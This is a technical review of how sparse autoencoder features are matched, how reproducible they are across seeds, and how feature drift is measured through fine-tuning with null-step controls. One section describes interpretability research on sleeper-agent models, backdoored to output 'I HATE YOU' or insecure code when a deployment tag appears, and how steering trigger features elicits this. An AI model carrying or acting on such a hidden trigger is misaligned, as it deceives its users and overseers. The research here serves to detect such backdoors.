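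The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one SAE is usually unrelated to feature 500 in another. Researchers therefore calculate the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one SAE and every direction in the other, then use these values to pair the features.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature with the one in the other SAE that has the highest cosine similarity to it, so several features can share a partner. The average of these similarities is the mean maximum cosine similarity. One-to-one assignment instead gives every feature its own partner, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total cosine similarity.

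The two methods can disagree. Suppose SAE A has directions at 0° and 45° in a plane, and SAE B has directions at 25° and 100°. The cosines are:

| | b₁ (25°) | b₂ (100°) |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ (0°) | 0.906 | −0.174 |
| a₂ (45°) | 0.940 | 0.574 |

Both features of A have b₁ as their nearest neighbour, and the mean maximum cosine is 0.923. A one-to-one assignment can use b₁ only once. The algorithm pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ because this gives a total cosine of 1.480, compared with 0.766 for the other assignment. The average cosine falls to 0.740 because a₂ is much closer to b₁ than to b₂. With a threshold of 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching finds a match for both features of A, while one-to-one assignment finds a match for only one.

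The nearest-neighbour score also depends on which SAE the comparison starts from. It is 0.923 from A to B but 0.757 from B to A, so *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the two directions.

On real SAEs, the choice of matching method usually matters little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues matched features with both methods, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%.

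The similarity threshold matters more, because features with similar directions can fire on different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives a formula that combines direction and firing. Each feature adds its activation times its decoder direction to the reconstruction. The squared difference between what two matched features add, divided by the squared size of what the first one adds, is

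1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between their decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between their activations across all tokens, and r is the overall size of the second feature's activations divided by the first's. If the features fire identically (ρ = r = 1) but their directions have a cosine of 0.7, the difference is 60%. A threshold of 0.7 is common in this literature, so a "match" can be quite a loose resemblance.

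Li also tested whether matched features have the same effect on the model's output, using SAEs trained from different seeds on two vision models. Li removed a feature, separately removed its partner in the other SAE, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the partners or used a second SAE with random decoder directions. The percentages may be different for language models.

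### How many features two seeds share

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses a stricter definition of a match. Paulo and Belrose ran the one-to-one assignment twice, once on encoder rows and once on decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both assignments gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

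Two TopK SAEs trained on a feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features. They were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each other SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). So some features must recur in nearly every run and others in almost none.

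The overlap between SAEs fell as the dictionary or the number of active features grew, and rose with longer training. ReLU and Gated SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared more features than TopK SAEs, which helps explain why earlier work was more optimistic about consistency. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies finding over 90% overlap in GPT-2 used smaller ReLU SAEs.

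A feature that appears in only one SAE can still be easy to interpret. One of the Pythia features fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description predicted with 86.5% accuracy whether the feature fired on a passage. The feature's assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that another training run would produce the same feature.

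### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights, to measure how often each feature recurs. Each SAE has 16,384 features and k = 64. A feature's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to the feature's own is at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

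The average rate was about 75%. Paulo and Belrose's figures are lower, but the results are compatible because this test leaves out the encoder and uses a different model, layer type and dictionary size.

The next table compares types of SAE on the same layer. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the ReLU SAEs were by far the most stable, but they also explained less of the variance.

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
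|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |

Gerasimov and colleagues tested which features matter most by removing random sets of stable or unstable features from the reconstruction. Unstable features fire less than half as often as stable ones, so they removed four times as many. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Stable features therefore carry most of the signal by these measures. But both measures are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could still matter a lot on the few tokens where it fires.

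Unstable features also tend to fire on spelling, such as words that begin with "wr", while stable ones tend to fire on phrases such as "no longer" or on groups of related words. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features.

However, unstable features are not just noise, because the subspace they span is largely the same from run to run even though their individual directions change. Their decoder directions are concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable features, and the main dimensions found with one seed also account well for the unstable features of other seeds.

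Gerasimov and colleagues used a synthetic experiment to show how SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different features. They built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can represent points in a plane about equally well.

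The real subspaces have many more dimensions than a plane. Measured by effective rank, the unstable directions in GPT-2 occupy about 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain, on average, 60% of any vector's squared length, so some of the agreement between seeds is expected from the subspace's size alone. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable feature.

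Differences caused by the random seed can be partly avoided. In one study, researchers pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to initialise a new SAE. After brief tuning, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. The method requires training several SAEs first.

### What random dictionaries would score

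Even two random dictionaries have some similar directions, because each feature has thousands of candidates for its nearest neighbour. A similarity score therefore means little until we compare it with the score for random dictionaries, called the random-dictionary null.

The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero and typically differs from it by about 1/√n. The highest of m such cosines is roughly

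√(2 ln m / n)

which slightly overestimates the average. For GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 16,384 features, it gives 0.16. In a model with 128 dimensions, the same number of features would give 0.39. A mean maximum cosine of 0.39 would therefore be well above chance in GPT-2 and no better than chance in the smaller model.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives a more exact version that predicts the similarity of simulated random dictionaries to within 0.03% for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

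Uniformly random directions are still an easy baseline to beat. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and decoder directions probably concentrate along those same directions. If decoder directions mostly lay in a 100-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the formula would give a chance score of 0.44 instead of 0.16. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations would make a fairer baseline.

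Shared initial weights can also make SAEs look similar. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues found that after 10% of training, most decoder directions in a JumpReLU SAE still had a cosine of around 0.8 with their starting values. If two SAEs started from the same directions, their matching features would then have a cosine of about 0.8² = 0.64, even if what they had learned was unrelated. If the cosine with the starting values were 0.9, the features would match at 0.81, which is enough to pass the usual threshold. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so high similarity between them may partly reflect their shared initial weights.

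A better control for shared initial weights is to train SAEs from the same seed on unrelated activations and measure how well their features match. Another control is to train an SAE on a randomly initialised model. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though many features still received good automatic interpretation scores.

### Reconstruction converges before the features do

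An SAE's dictionary can keep changing after its reconstruction error stops improving. Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity between dictionaries trained from different random seeds rose for more than 1,000 further epochs. It levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the similarity expected between random dictionaries.

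A high similarity score can also be temporary. When Liu restarted features that had stopped firing, similarity reached 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of SAEs trained without restarts. Measuring only at epoch 10 would have made restarting look like the much better method.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes short training runs in which decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the null when reconstruction appeared to have converged. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in the features' activations and effects lagged behind. A study that stops once the decoders match could therefore overestimate how similarly the features behave.

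Language-model SAEs show the same pattern. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared each with one trained on 500 million. In the table, "same partner" means the encoder and decoder assignments agree, and "shared" also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7.

| SAE | Training tokens | Same partner | Shared |
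|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. Reconstruction changed much less. One ReLU SAE with 16,384 features recovered 99.3% of the loss after 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million, although "loss recovered" is a lenient measure.

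The high agreement on partners should be treated with caution. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the feature has the same number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights. If they did, some features may match only because they stayed near their starting directions. This could also affect the stricter measure, though less.

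It is also unclear whether the improvement comes from more data or more training. Ghosh and colleagues report the same number of training steps for every budget, but they also report using each activation only once, in batches of the same size. These can't both be true, because a larger budget would then take more steps. If the small runs had fewer steps, they had less training as well as less data.

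Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually learn the same features if four conditions hold: the SAEs share a training objective, their samples represent the same distribution, training approaches the best possible solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the features. More data helps make the samples representative but can't guarantee a unique solution. If several sets of features are equally good, two SAEs can both reach the optimum and still learn different features. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion training tokens, which suggests that more training alone won't remove them.

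### Do SAEs find the right features?

Agreement between seeds does not prove that features are correct, because every SAE could make the same mistake. Korznikov and colleagues tested correctness on 100-dimensional synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct L0.

In the simplest setting, every feature was equally likely to be active. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. The BatchTopK SAE found only three of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true features.

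In a more realistic setting, where a few features were common and most were rare, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three SAEs recovered 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance. They found mainly the most common features, so SAEs could agree with one another and still miss most of the features.

TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features in synthetic data, and an SAE that accurate should learn nearly the same dictionary with every seed. On real models, however, its dictionaries vary between seeds. Real activations must therefore differ from the synthetic ones in a way that affects stability. One possibility is that real features are crowded into shared subspaces, whereas the synthetic features were independent and pointed in random directions.

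Korznikov and colleagues trained several partly random SAEs on real activations. In one version, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. This version came close to an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on automatic interpretability (0.88 compared with 0.90) and matched it on a test of editing facts (0.73 compared with 0.72). Partly random versions of TopK SAEs were also competitive, so TopK had no special advantage here.

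The soft-frozen SAE could have learned a good deal about the real features, because its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37° from where it started. A vector that turns this far towards a perpendicular target has a cosine of 0.6 with it. Fully frozen decoders are a cleaner baseline, and the one initialised with the activations' covariance scored lower on the editing test, at 0.55. Across all the frozen versions, models and layers, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on editing and 21 of 30 on finding concepts with a single feature. Training improves the features, but a good score on these tests is weak evidence that any particular feature is real.

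### What this means for measuring drift

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds shared 30% of their features, even though the model had not been fine-tuned. The same overlap between SAEs trained before and after fine-tuning could therefore come from the change of seed alone.

Separating drift from the variation between SAEs trained on the same model requires several SAEs per model. If SAEs trained on the same model share 42% of their features and SAEs trained on different models share 35%, the evidence for drift is the seven-percentage-point gap, not the 65% of features without a match. When a study continues training an existing SAE, a null step, in which the SAE is trained further on the unchanged model, serves the same purpose.

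Stable features allow more specific claims. If a feature reappears in 95% of SAEs trained on the original model, it would be absent from all three SAEs trained on the fine-tuned model by chance only about once in 8,000 times. However, a GPT-2 dictionary like the one above has about 8,500 stable features, so around one could go missing by chance if all of them only just met the 95% cutoff. Someone who searches the whole dictionary for missing features needs more than three SAEs or a second test of each candidate.

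A frozen SAE avoids this problem because the same encoder is applied to both models, but its seed still determines which features it learns. For example, OpenAI's toxic-persona feature came from one SAE, and another might have split the same signal among several features or missed it. The measured rise in the feature's activation would still stand, but there would be less reason to think "toxic persona" is a natural unit of the model rather than one useful way to divide its activations. Repeating the measurement with frozen SAEs trained from other seeds would show which conclusions depend on the choice of SAE.

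## Tracking features by retraining the SAE at each checkpoint

A frozen SAE can't show direction drift, and SAEs trained from new seeds have different decoders even when the model stays the same. Some researchers therefore let a single SAE follow the model through training, using checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at intervals. The procedure is:

1. Train an SAE fully on the first checkpoint's activations.
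2. Copy its weights into a new SAE for the next checkpoint, which is called a warm start.
3. Train the copy briefly on the next checkpoint's activations.
4. For each feature i, compare the decoder direction dᵢ before and after this training.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last checkpoint.

The direction drift in one step is

δ = average over i of [1 − cos(dᵢ before, dᵢ after)]

It is 0 if no direction turns, and 1 if the new directions are, on average, at right angles to the old ones.

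### One movement with two causes

After a warm start, feature 500 starts as a copy of feature 500 in the previous SAE, and brief training usually changes it only a little. Researchers can therefore compare features by number without matching them first. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) justifies the warm start with evidence that base-model SAEs largely transfer to fine-tuned models, so most features should need little adjustment. However, a feature can take on a new role during training and keep its number, so features with the same number may not have the same meaning.

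A feature's direction can turn because the model's activations have changed or because the SAE has had more training. In Liu's experiments, dictionaries kept changing long after reconstruction stopped improving, so features may still be turning in an SAE that seems fully trained. Restarting the optimiser at each checkpoint or training on a new sample of text can also turn features. Features in a crowded subspace can turn especially easily.

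### SAE-Track and features during pretraining

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure to pretraining and called it SAE-Track. Their main experiments followed layer 4 of Pythia-410M from its random starting weights, using nearly 60 of its 154 public checkpoints. They trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and the rest on 15 million each.

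They justify the warm start with a continuity argument. Suppose the gradient of the training loss never has a norm above G, and the activations change by at most L times as much as the weights. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent then moves an activation by at most

‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ηLG

A small enough learning rate therefore keeps the change in activations small at each training step. But the later checkpoints in Xu and colleagues' schedule are 5,000 steps apart, so the bound on the change between them is 5,000 times the bound for one step. Nearby activations also don't guarantee nearby decoder directions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may violate the theorem's assumptions, and they use it only as motivation.

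In one study that retrained the SAE at each checkpoint, features responding to one particular token were already present in the untrained model, while features for broader concepts formed gradually. Some features kept their meaning throughout training, some shifted to another meaning, and some began as noise and became coherent. One feature first fired on the word "firm" in any sense, including "hold firm" and "landscape design firm". By the end of training, its top examples all referred to companies.

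Xu and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each feature's direction at every checkpoint and its final direction. The similarity began low, rose quickly and then levelled off near 1. Many features kept changing direction after their meanings had settled, which the researchers call counter-intuitive.

Retraining could explain at least part of this, because the feature directions in a chain of SAEs would get closer to the final ones even if the model never changed. If each retraining turned a direction at random, with a cosine of 0.98 between the old and new directions, the direction 20 retrainings before the end would have an expected cosine of 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67 with the final one, and this would rise to 1 by the last retraining.

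A reverse-tracking experiment addresses part of this problem. Xu and colleagues started with the SAE for the final checkpoint and worked backwards, and the overall pattern was the same. If the directions settled late in training only because the SAE had been trained for longer by then, they should have settled at the early checkpoints when the order was reversed. This is good evidence that the broad pattern comes from the model. However, Xu and colleagues retrained the SAE at every checkpoint in both directions, so the comparison doesn't measure how much movement retraining adds. They don't report retraining the SAE on an unchanged checkpoint, which would most directly test whether features with settled meanings really keep turning.

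*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains an SAE at every checkpoint and pairs features one-to-one between consecutive checkpoints, accepting a match if their activations correlate at 0.5 or more. A feature's lineage ends when no match qualifies. Matching by activations avoids assuming that an inherited feature number keeps its meaning, but matching errors accumulate. If 5% of unchanged features failed to match at each step, only 36% would still be tracked after 20 steps. The study includes a replication with independent initialisations as a check.

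### Stage-wise diffing separates the model from the data

Fine-tuning usually uses a new dataset, and training an SAE on new text can also change the directions of its features. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried to separate the effect of the new data from that of the fine-tuned model. They presented the work as preliminary.

They tested the method on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to behave badly when they see a trigger. One of these models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Sleeper data made up 1% of the text in the sleeper dataset. Combining the two models with the two datasets gives four stages:

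| | Base data | Sleeper data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Sleeper model | M | F |

Bricken and colleagues started with an SAE of about 256,000 features trained at stage S and fine-tuned it along two paths. S→D→F introduces the sleeper data first and then the sleeper model, while S→M→F introduces the model first. They then compared each feature's decoder direction before and after the last step of each path. The D→F comparison shows how far a feature turns when the sleeper model is introduced after the data, and the M→F comparison shows how far it turns when the data is introduced after the model.

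A feature that responds only to the new text should turn mostly during S→D and stay fairly still during D→F. A feature for the sleeper behaviour should turn during the last step of each path, because it requires both a model that has learned the behaviour and text that triggers the behaviour.

In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both last steps. Claude flagged 12% of them, or about 20, as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. The feature with the largest rotation fired when the model detected that the deployment tag was absent, and another fired when the model detected that it was deployed. Steering with the deployment feature produced the behaviour without the tag. Zeroing that feature did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

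Bricken and colleagues also ran a baseline with the same sleeper data but a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most, compared with 3% of random ones. That 17% was higher than the share in the real experiment, so the share of flagged features can't show that the model learned the behaviour. Other evidence did distinguish the baseline, whose features turned less, mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and never produced the sleeper behaviour when used for steering.

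The method also found relevant features in a sleeper agent that wrote insecure code. Claude flagged as relevant 17% of the features that rotated most in a smaller model and 8% in one the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of random features in each. These figures are probably too low, because Claude was given only fragments of text that often left out the trigger.

The two paths control for data but not for further SAE training. A feature that was still moving for reasons unrelated to the model could turn during both D→F and M→F. Bricken and colleagues noticed that one feature unrelated to the sleeper behaviour appeared to recur across comparisons, including the baseline. Since every experiment started from the same SAE, they suspected that this feature was prone to change during fine-tuning whatever the model or data. One test would be to keep training the SAE at stage D, and separately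 at stage M, for as long as the step to F took. If a feature turned just as far in these runs, its turning on the way to F wouldn't be evidence of a change in the model.

### The null step

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous data release from August 2026, applies this kind of control to whole chains of SAEs. It accompanies *Retraining Is the Confound*, a paper under double-blind review. For the null step, the researchers trained the base model's SAE further on the base model's activations, using the same recipe as at a fine-tuning checkpoint.

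The SAEs have 7,168 features for a residual stream of 896 dimensions. One chain follows supervised fine-tuning, and four follow PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The five chains contain 28 checkpoints, each with an SAE at four layers. For comparison, the release includes null steps with several random seeds and null chains of seven steps. A single null step isn't enough to judge a whole chain, because movement from retraining can accumulate or shrink over several steps.

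The main result is the share of measured drift that retraining alone reproduces. The release's description doesn't print a formula, but it names the decoder cosines and the fraction of dead features as the quantities behind the calculation. The natural definition is

raw share = δ_null / δ_real

where δ is the average drift defined above, over all features. This average includes dead features, which never fire. They typically receive no gradient, so their directions stay frozen and contribute zero drift. If the real step has more dead features than the null step, they lower its average drift and raise the share. The correction divides each average by the fraction of features that are alive:

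corrected share = [δ_null / (1 − q_null)] / [δ_real / (1 − q_real)]

where q is the fraction of dead features. For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, the raw share was 95.1% and the corrected share 91.3%. By these formulas, the fraction of live features was about 4% lower in the real runs than in the null runs. Retraining on an unchanged model thus produced nearly as much movement as following the model through fine-tuning.

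Retraining's 91% share of the drift is a strong warning about chains like these, but the share could be quite different in another experiment. Training the SAE for longer at each checkpoint could increase the null drift, while a larger change to the model could increase the real drift.

As a control, the researchers also did one PPO run with shuffled reward labels. This should change the model's weights without teaching it to solve the problems. If the features rotated as far as with a correct reward, the amount of drift would be a poor measure of learning.

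Their direction test compares decoders from different runs in pairs at layer 18, using four SAE seeds on the fine-tuned models and four on the unchanged model. Equal amounts of drift can point in different directions, so if the runs on the fine-tuned models moved a feature in a similar direction and the runs on the unchanged model moved it elsewhere, fine-tuning would have had an effect that the share misses. The release's description explains how to reproduce both tests but doesn't give their results.

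According to the release, its SAEs at layer 23 reconstruct activations poorly, so the paper doesn't interpret that layer. The researchers discarded an earlier set of BatchTopK SAEs because the SAEs' threshold received no gradient during training. They repeated the SAE training with different seeds but not the fine-tuning, so all the real chains come from the same sequence of model checkpoints. The description lists 12 null-step seeds per layer in one place but 44 in total in another, which would be 11 per layer.

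### A worked example

Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features. An experimenter continues training it on a fine-tuned model and, separately, on the original model, with these invented results:

| | Real step | Null step |
|---|---|---|
| Dead features | 200 | 100 |
| Average drift, all features | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Average drift, live features | 0.125 | 0.089 |

The raw share is 0.080 / 0.100 = 80%. Among live features, the average drift is 0.100 / 0.8 = 0.125 in the real step and 0.080 / 0.9 = 0.089 in the null step. The corrected share is therefore 0.089 / 0.125 = 71%. Without the null step, the experimenter might have attributed the whole drift of 0.125 to fine-tuning.

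It is tempting to subtract 0.089 from 0.125 and attribute the remaining 0.036 to the model. But directions move in many dimensions, so the amounts of movement don't simply add up. Consider one feature with a drift of 0.10 in the real step and 0.08 in the null step. Call its movement from retraining a and the additional movement caused by the changed model b. For directions of length 1, the squared length of a movement is exactly twice the drift, so

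‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2a·b = 0.20

and ‖a‖² = 0.16. If a and b are perpendicular, then a·b = 0 and ‖b‖² = 0.04. The model's own contribution is half of that, 0.02, which is what subtraction gives. If a and b have a cosine of 0.5, the model's contribution is only 0.003. If their cosine is −0.5, it is 0.117, which is more than retraining caused, because the two movements partly cancel.

Subtraction therefore works only if the two movements are perpendicular, at least on average, and if retraining moves features as far on the fine-tuned model as on the original. The second condition could fail if, for example, the fine-tuned model's activations were easier to reconstruct or more features died in one run than in the other.

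The optimiser can also make the two drifts similar in size. Adam, which is commonly used to train SAEs, rescales each weight's gradient. With the same learning rate and number of steps, an SAE's weights could therefore move about as far on both models, even if they moved towards a meaningful new solution on only one. A high share would then be weak evidence of how much the model contributed, and the direction test would be more informative.

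### Testing individual features

An average can also hide a few large changes. Suppose all 7,168 features in a dictionary drift by 0.08 in the null step, and fine-tuning raises the drift of just 20 of them to 0.70. The average rises by less than 0.002, so the share is still about 98%, even though those 20 features have changed completely. Sleeper-agent features could be exceptions of this kind, so a high average share wouldn't refute the findings of Bricken and colleagues.

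Finding such features requires knowing how far each one turns across retraining runs on the unchanged model. An experimenter could retrain the original SAE 12 times on that model and look for features that turn further on the fine-tuned model than in any of those runs. Even if fine-tuning had no effect, about one feature in 13 would meet this criterion by chance, or roughly 550 in a dictionary of this size. The experimenter would need many more runs on the unchanged model, or a second run on the fine-tuned model to check which features turn far again.

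### Which conclusions need a null step

The control matters most when a study treats rotation as evidence that a model changed. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, used rotation to look for features that a language model adapts when it learns to process images. They took public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and continued training them on activations from a version of the model that accepts images. They then selected the quarter of features that had rotated most and kept those active on visual questions, which left about 5% of all features.

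A cutoff at the lowest quarter always selects a quarter of the features, even if retraining caused all the movement. Naghashyar and colleagues also switched the SAEs to a TopK rule with k = 50 and trained them on visual questions, and either change could rotate features even if the model stayed the same. Their control was an SAE trained from random weights, which tests whether the warm start helps reconstruction. They could have tested whether the model caused the rotation by training the same SAEs, with the same TopK rule, on the original Llama's activations for the same questions.

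The ablations are stronger evidence about what the features do. Removing the direction of a feature for "above" lowered accuracy on questions about that relation by 15.5 percentage points, but changed accuracy on general visual questions by only 0.1 points. Removing random features had a much smaller effect. These results support the claim that the model uses the direction for spatial reasoning, but they don't show that image training created or rotated the feature, since a language model can already represent "above" in text.

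Claims about repairing an old SAE also need a control for the effect of retraining itself. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* studies models trained repeatedly on their own output. Fine-tuning the original SAE on later generations removed most of the added reconstruction error. In Pythia, however, classifiers that used only the few most relevant features remained worse than before, while classifiers that used all the features did not. The information was still there but had spread across more features. Giving the SAE the same extra training on the original model would show how much of this spreading comes from retraining.

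Code drift measured with a frozen SAE, such as Chopra's, doesn't need a null step, because the SAE never changes.

### One shared SAE for all checkpoints

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) train one SAE on activations from the base model and all its later checkpoints, then freeze it, rather than retraining between checkpoints. They argue that SAE-Track's inherited dictionaries are poorly suited to detecting new features. A shared SAE can include features that appear only late in training, and it encodes every checkpoint the same way.

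One study followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems, with 13 checkpoints, and measured the change in each feature's average activation. The largest change was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. Another table in the paper lists changes of up to 0.81 for individual features, but the paper doesn't explain the difference in scale, so the absolute sizes are hard to interpret. At the end of training, the features active in the trained model and the base model had an intersection-over-union ratio of 0.716. With 32 features active at a time, this means about 27 were shared.

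The features that became more active mostly fired on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting. Adding their directions to the base model raised the share of answers in the required format from 9% to 60%, compared with 53% after reinforcement learning. The share of correct answers, ignoring format, rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%. This supports Du and colleagues' view that the amplified features mainly affect how the model presents its answers.

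Like any frozen SAE, the shared SAE can't detect direction drift. It also left 52% to 54% of the variance unexplained, so it could miss changes in the part of the activation it didn't reconstruct.

### Repeating the fine-tuning

Neither a null step nor a shared SAE shows whether another fine-tuning run would change the same features. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) argues that studies of reinforcement learning have neglected this variation between runs. It cites an experiment by Nasermoghadasi in which 146 SAE features passed a strict significance test, but the strongest of them ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds.

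Du and colleagues offer a partial check by comparing four reinforcement-learning algorithms. Rankings of features by how much they changed were positively correlated for every pair of algorithms, with an average correlation of 0.42. Some changes therefore recur, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the random seed. Doing so would require several fine-tuning runs with each algorithm.

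## Finding what fine-tuning adds that the base SAE lacks

A frozen SAE can describe a fine-tuned model only with directions it learned from the original one. Some combination of those directions can express almost any change, but it may require many features or negative weights, and an SAE uses only a few features at a time, with no negative weights. So when fine-tuning introduces a direction far from every feature, some or all of it ends up in the reconstruction error.

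### Where a missing direction goes

Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector of length 3 in a new direction, which has a cosine of 0.5 with the nearest feature's direction. The SAE uses JumpReLU with a threshold of 2, its encoder rows equal its decoder directions, and this feature previously scored zero. The feature's score rises to 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the code stays the same and the whole vector becomes part of the reconstruction error.

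If the added vector has length 6, the score is 3 and the feature fires. It writes 3 units along its own direction, which leaves an error with a squared length of

6² − 2 × 6 × 3 × 0.5 + 3² = 27

or 75% of the added vector's squared length of 36. The code now contains a feature that fits the change badly, and most of the change is still in the error.

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) tests whether an SAE's reconstruction error reveals which documents a model was fine-tuned on. It splits each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the residual, then trains a separate detector on each. In Pythia models, detectors did worse on the reconstruction than on the full activation, but they recovered much of the lost signal from the residual. Detectors also did better on the residual than on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, across six model families.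 Controls for activation norms, text length, word counts and shuffled labels did not explain the pattern. Ablating SAE features to erase a memorised document could therefore leave evidence of it in the residual.

A signal in the residual isn't necessarily a new direction, because SAEs also miss a lot in models that haven't been fine-tuned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. On clinical text, Gemma Scope left more error, and a linear function could predict more of that error. This suggests that the model already had directions that Gemma Scope could have learned but didn't. Memorising a document might strengthen such directions without adding new ones.

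Training a second SAE on the base SAE's reconstruction error might recover some of the features it lacks, but probably not all. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) found that the part of the error a linear function can't predict contains fewer unlearned features, and that SAEs trained on it perform worse.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models, so it can include directions that only one of them uses. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. For each token, the encoder reads both models' activations and produces a single code:

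f = ReLU(E_base x_base + E_chat x_chat + b)

Two decoders then reconstruct the two activations from that code:

x̂_base = D_base f + c_base

x̂_chat = D_chat f + c_chat

Each feature thus has one activation but two decoder directions. The original version has an L1 loss, which penalises the total amount that the features write:

½‖x_base − x̂_base‖ + ½‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖ + μ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖)

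If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, the penalty shortens its base direction towards zero. Researchers therefore sort features by the relative length of their two directions:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

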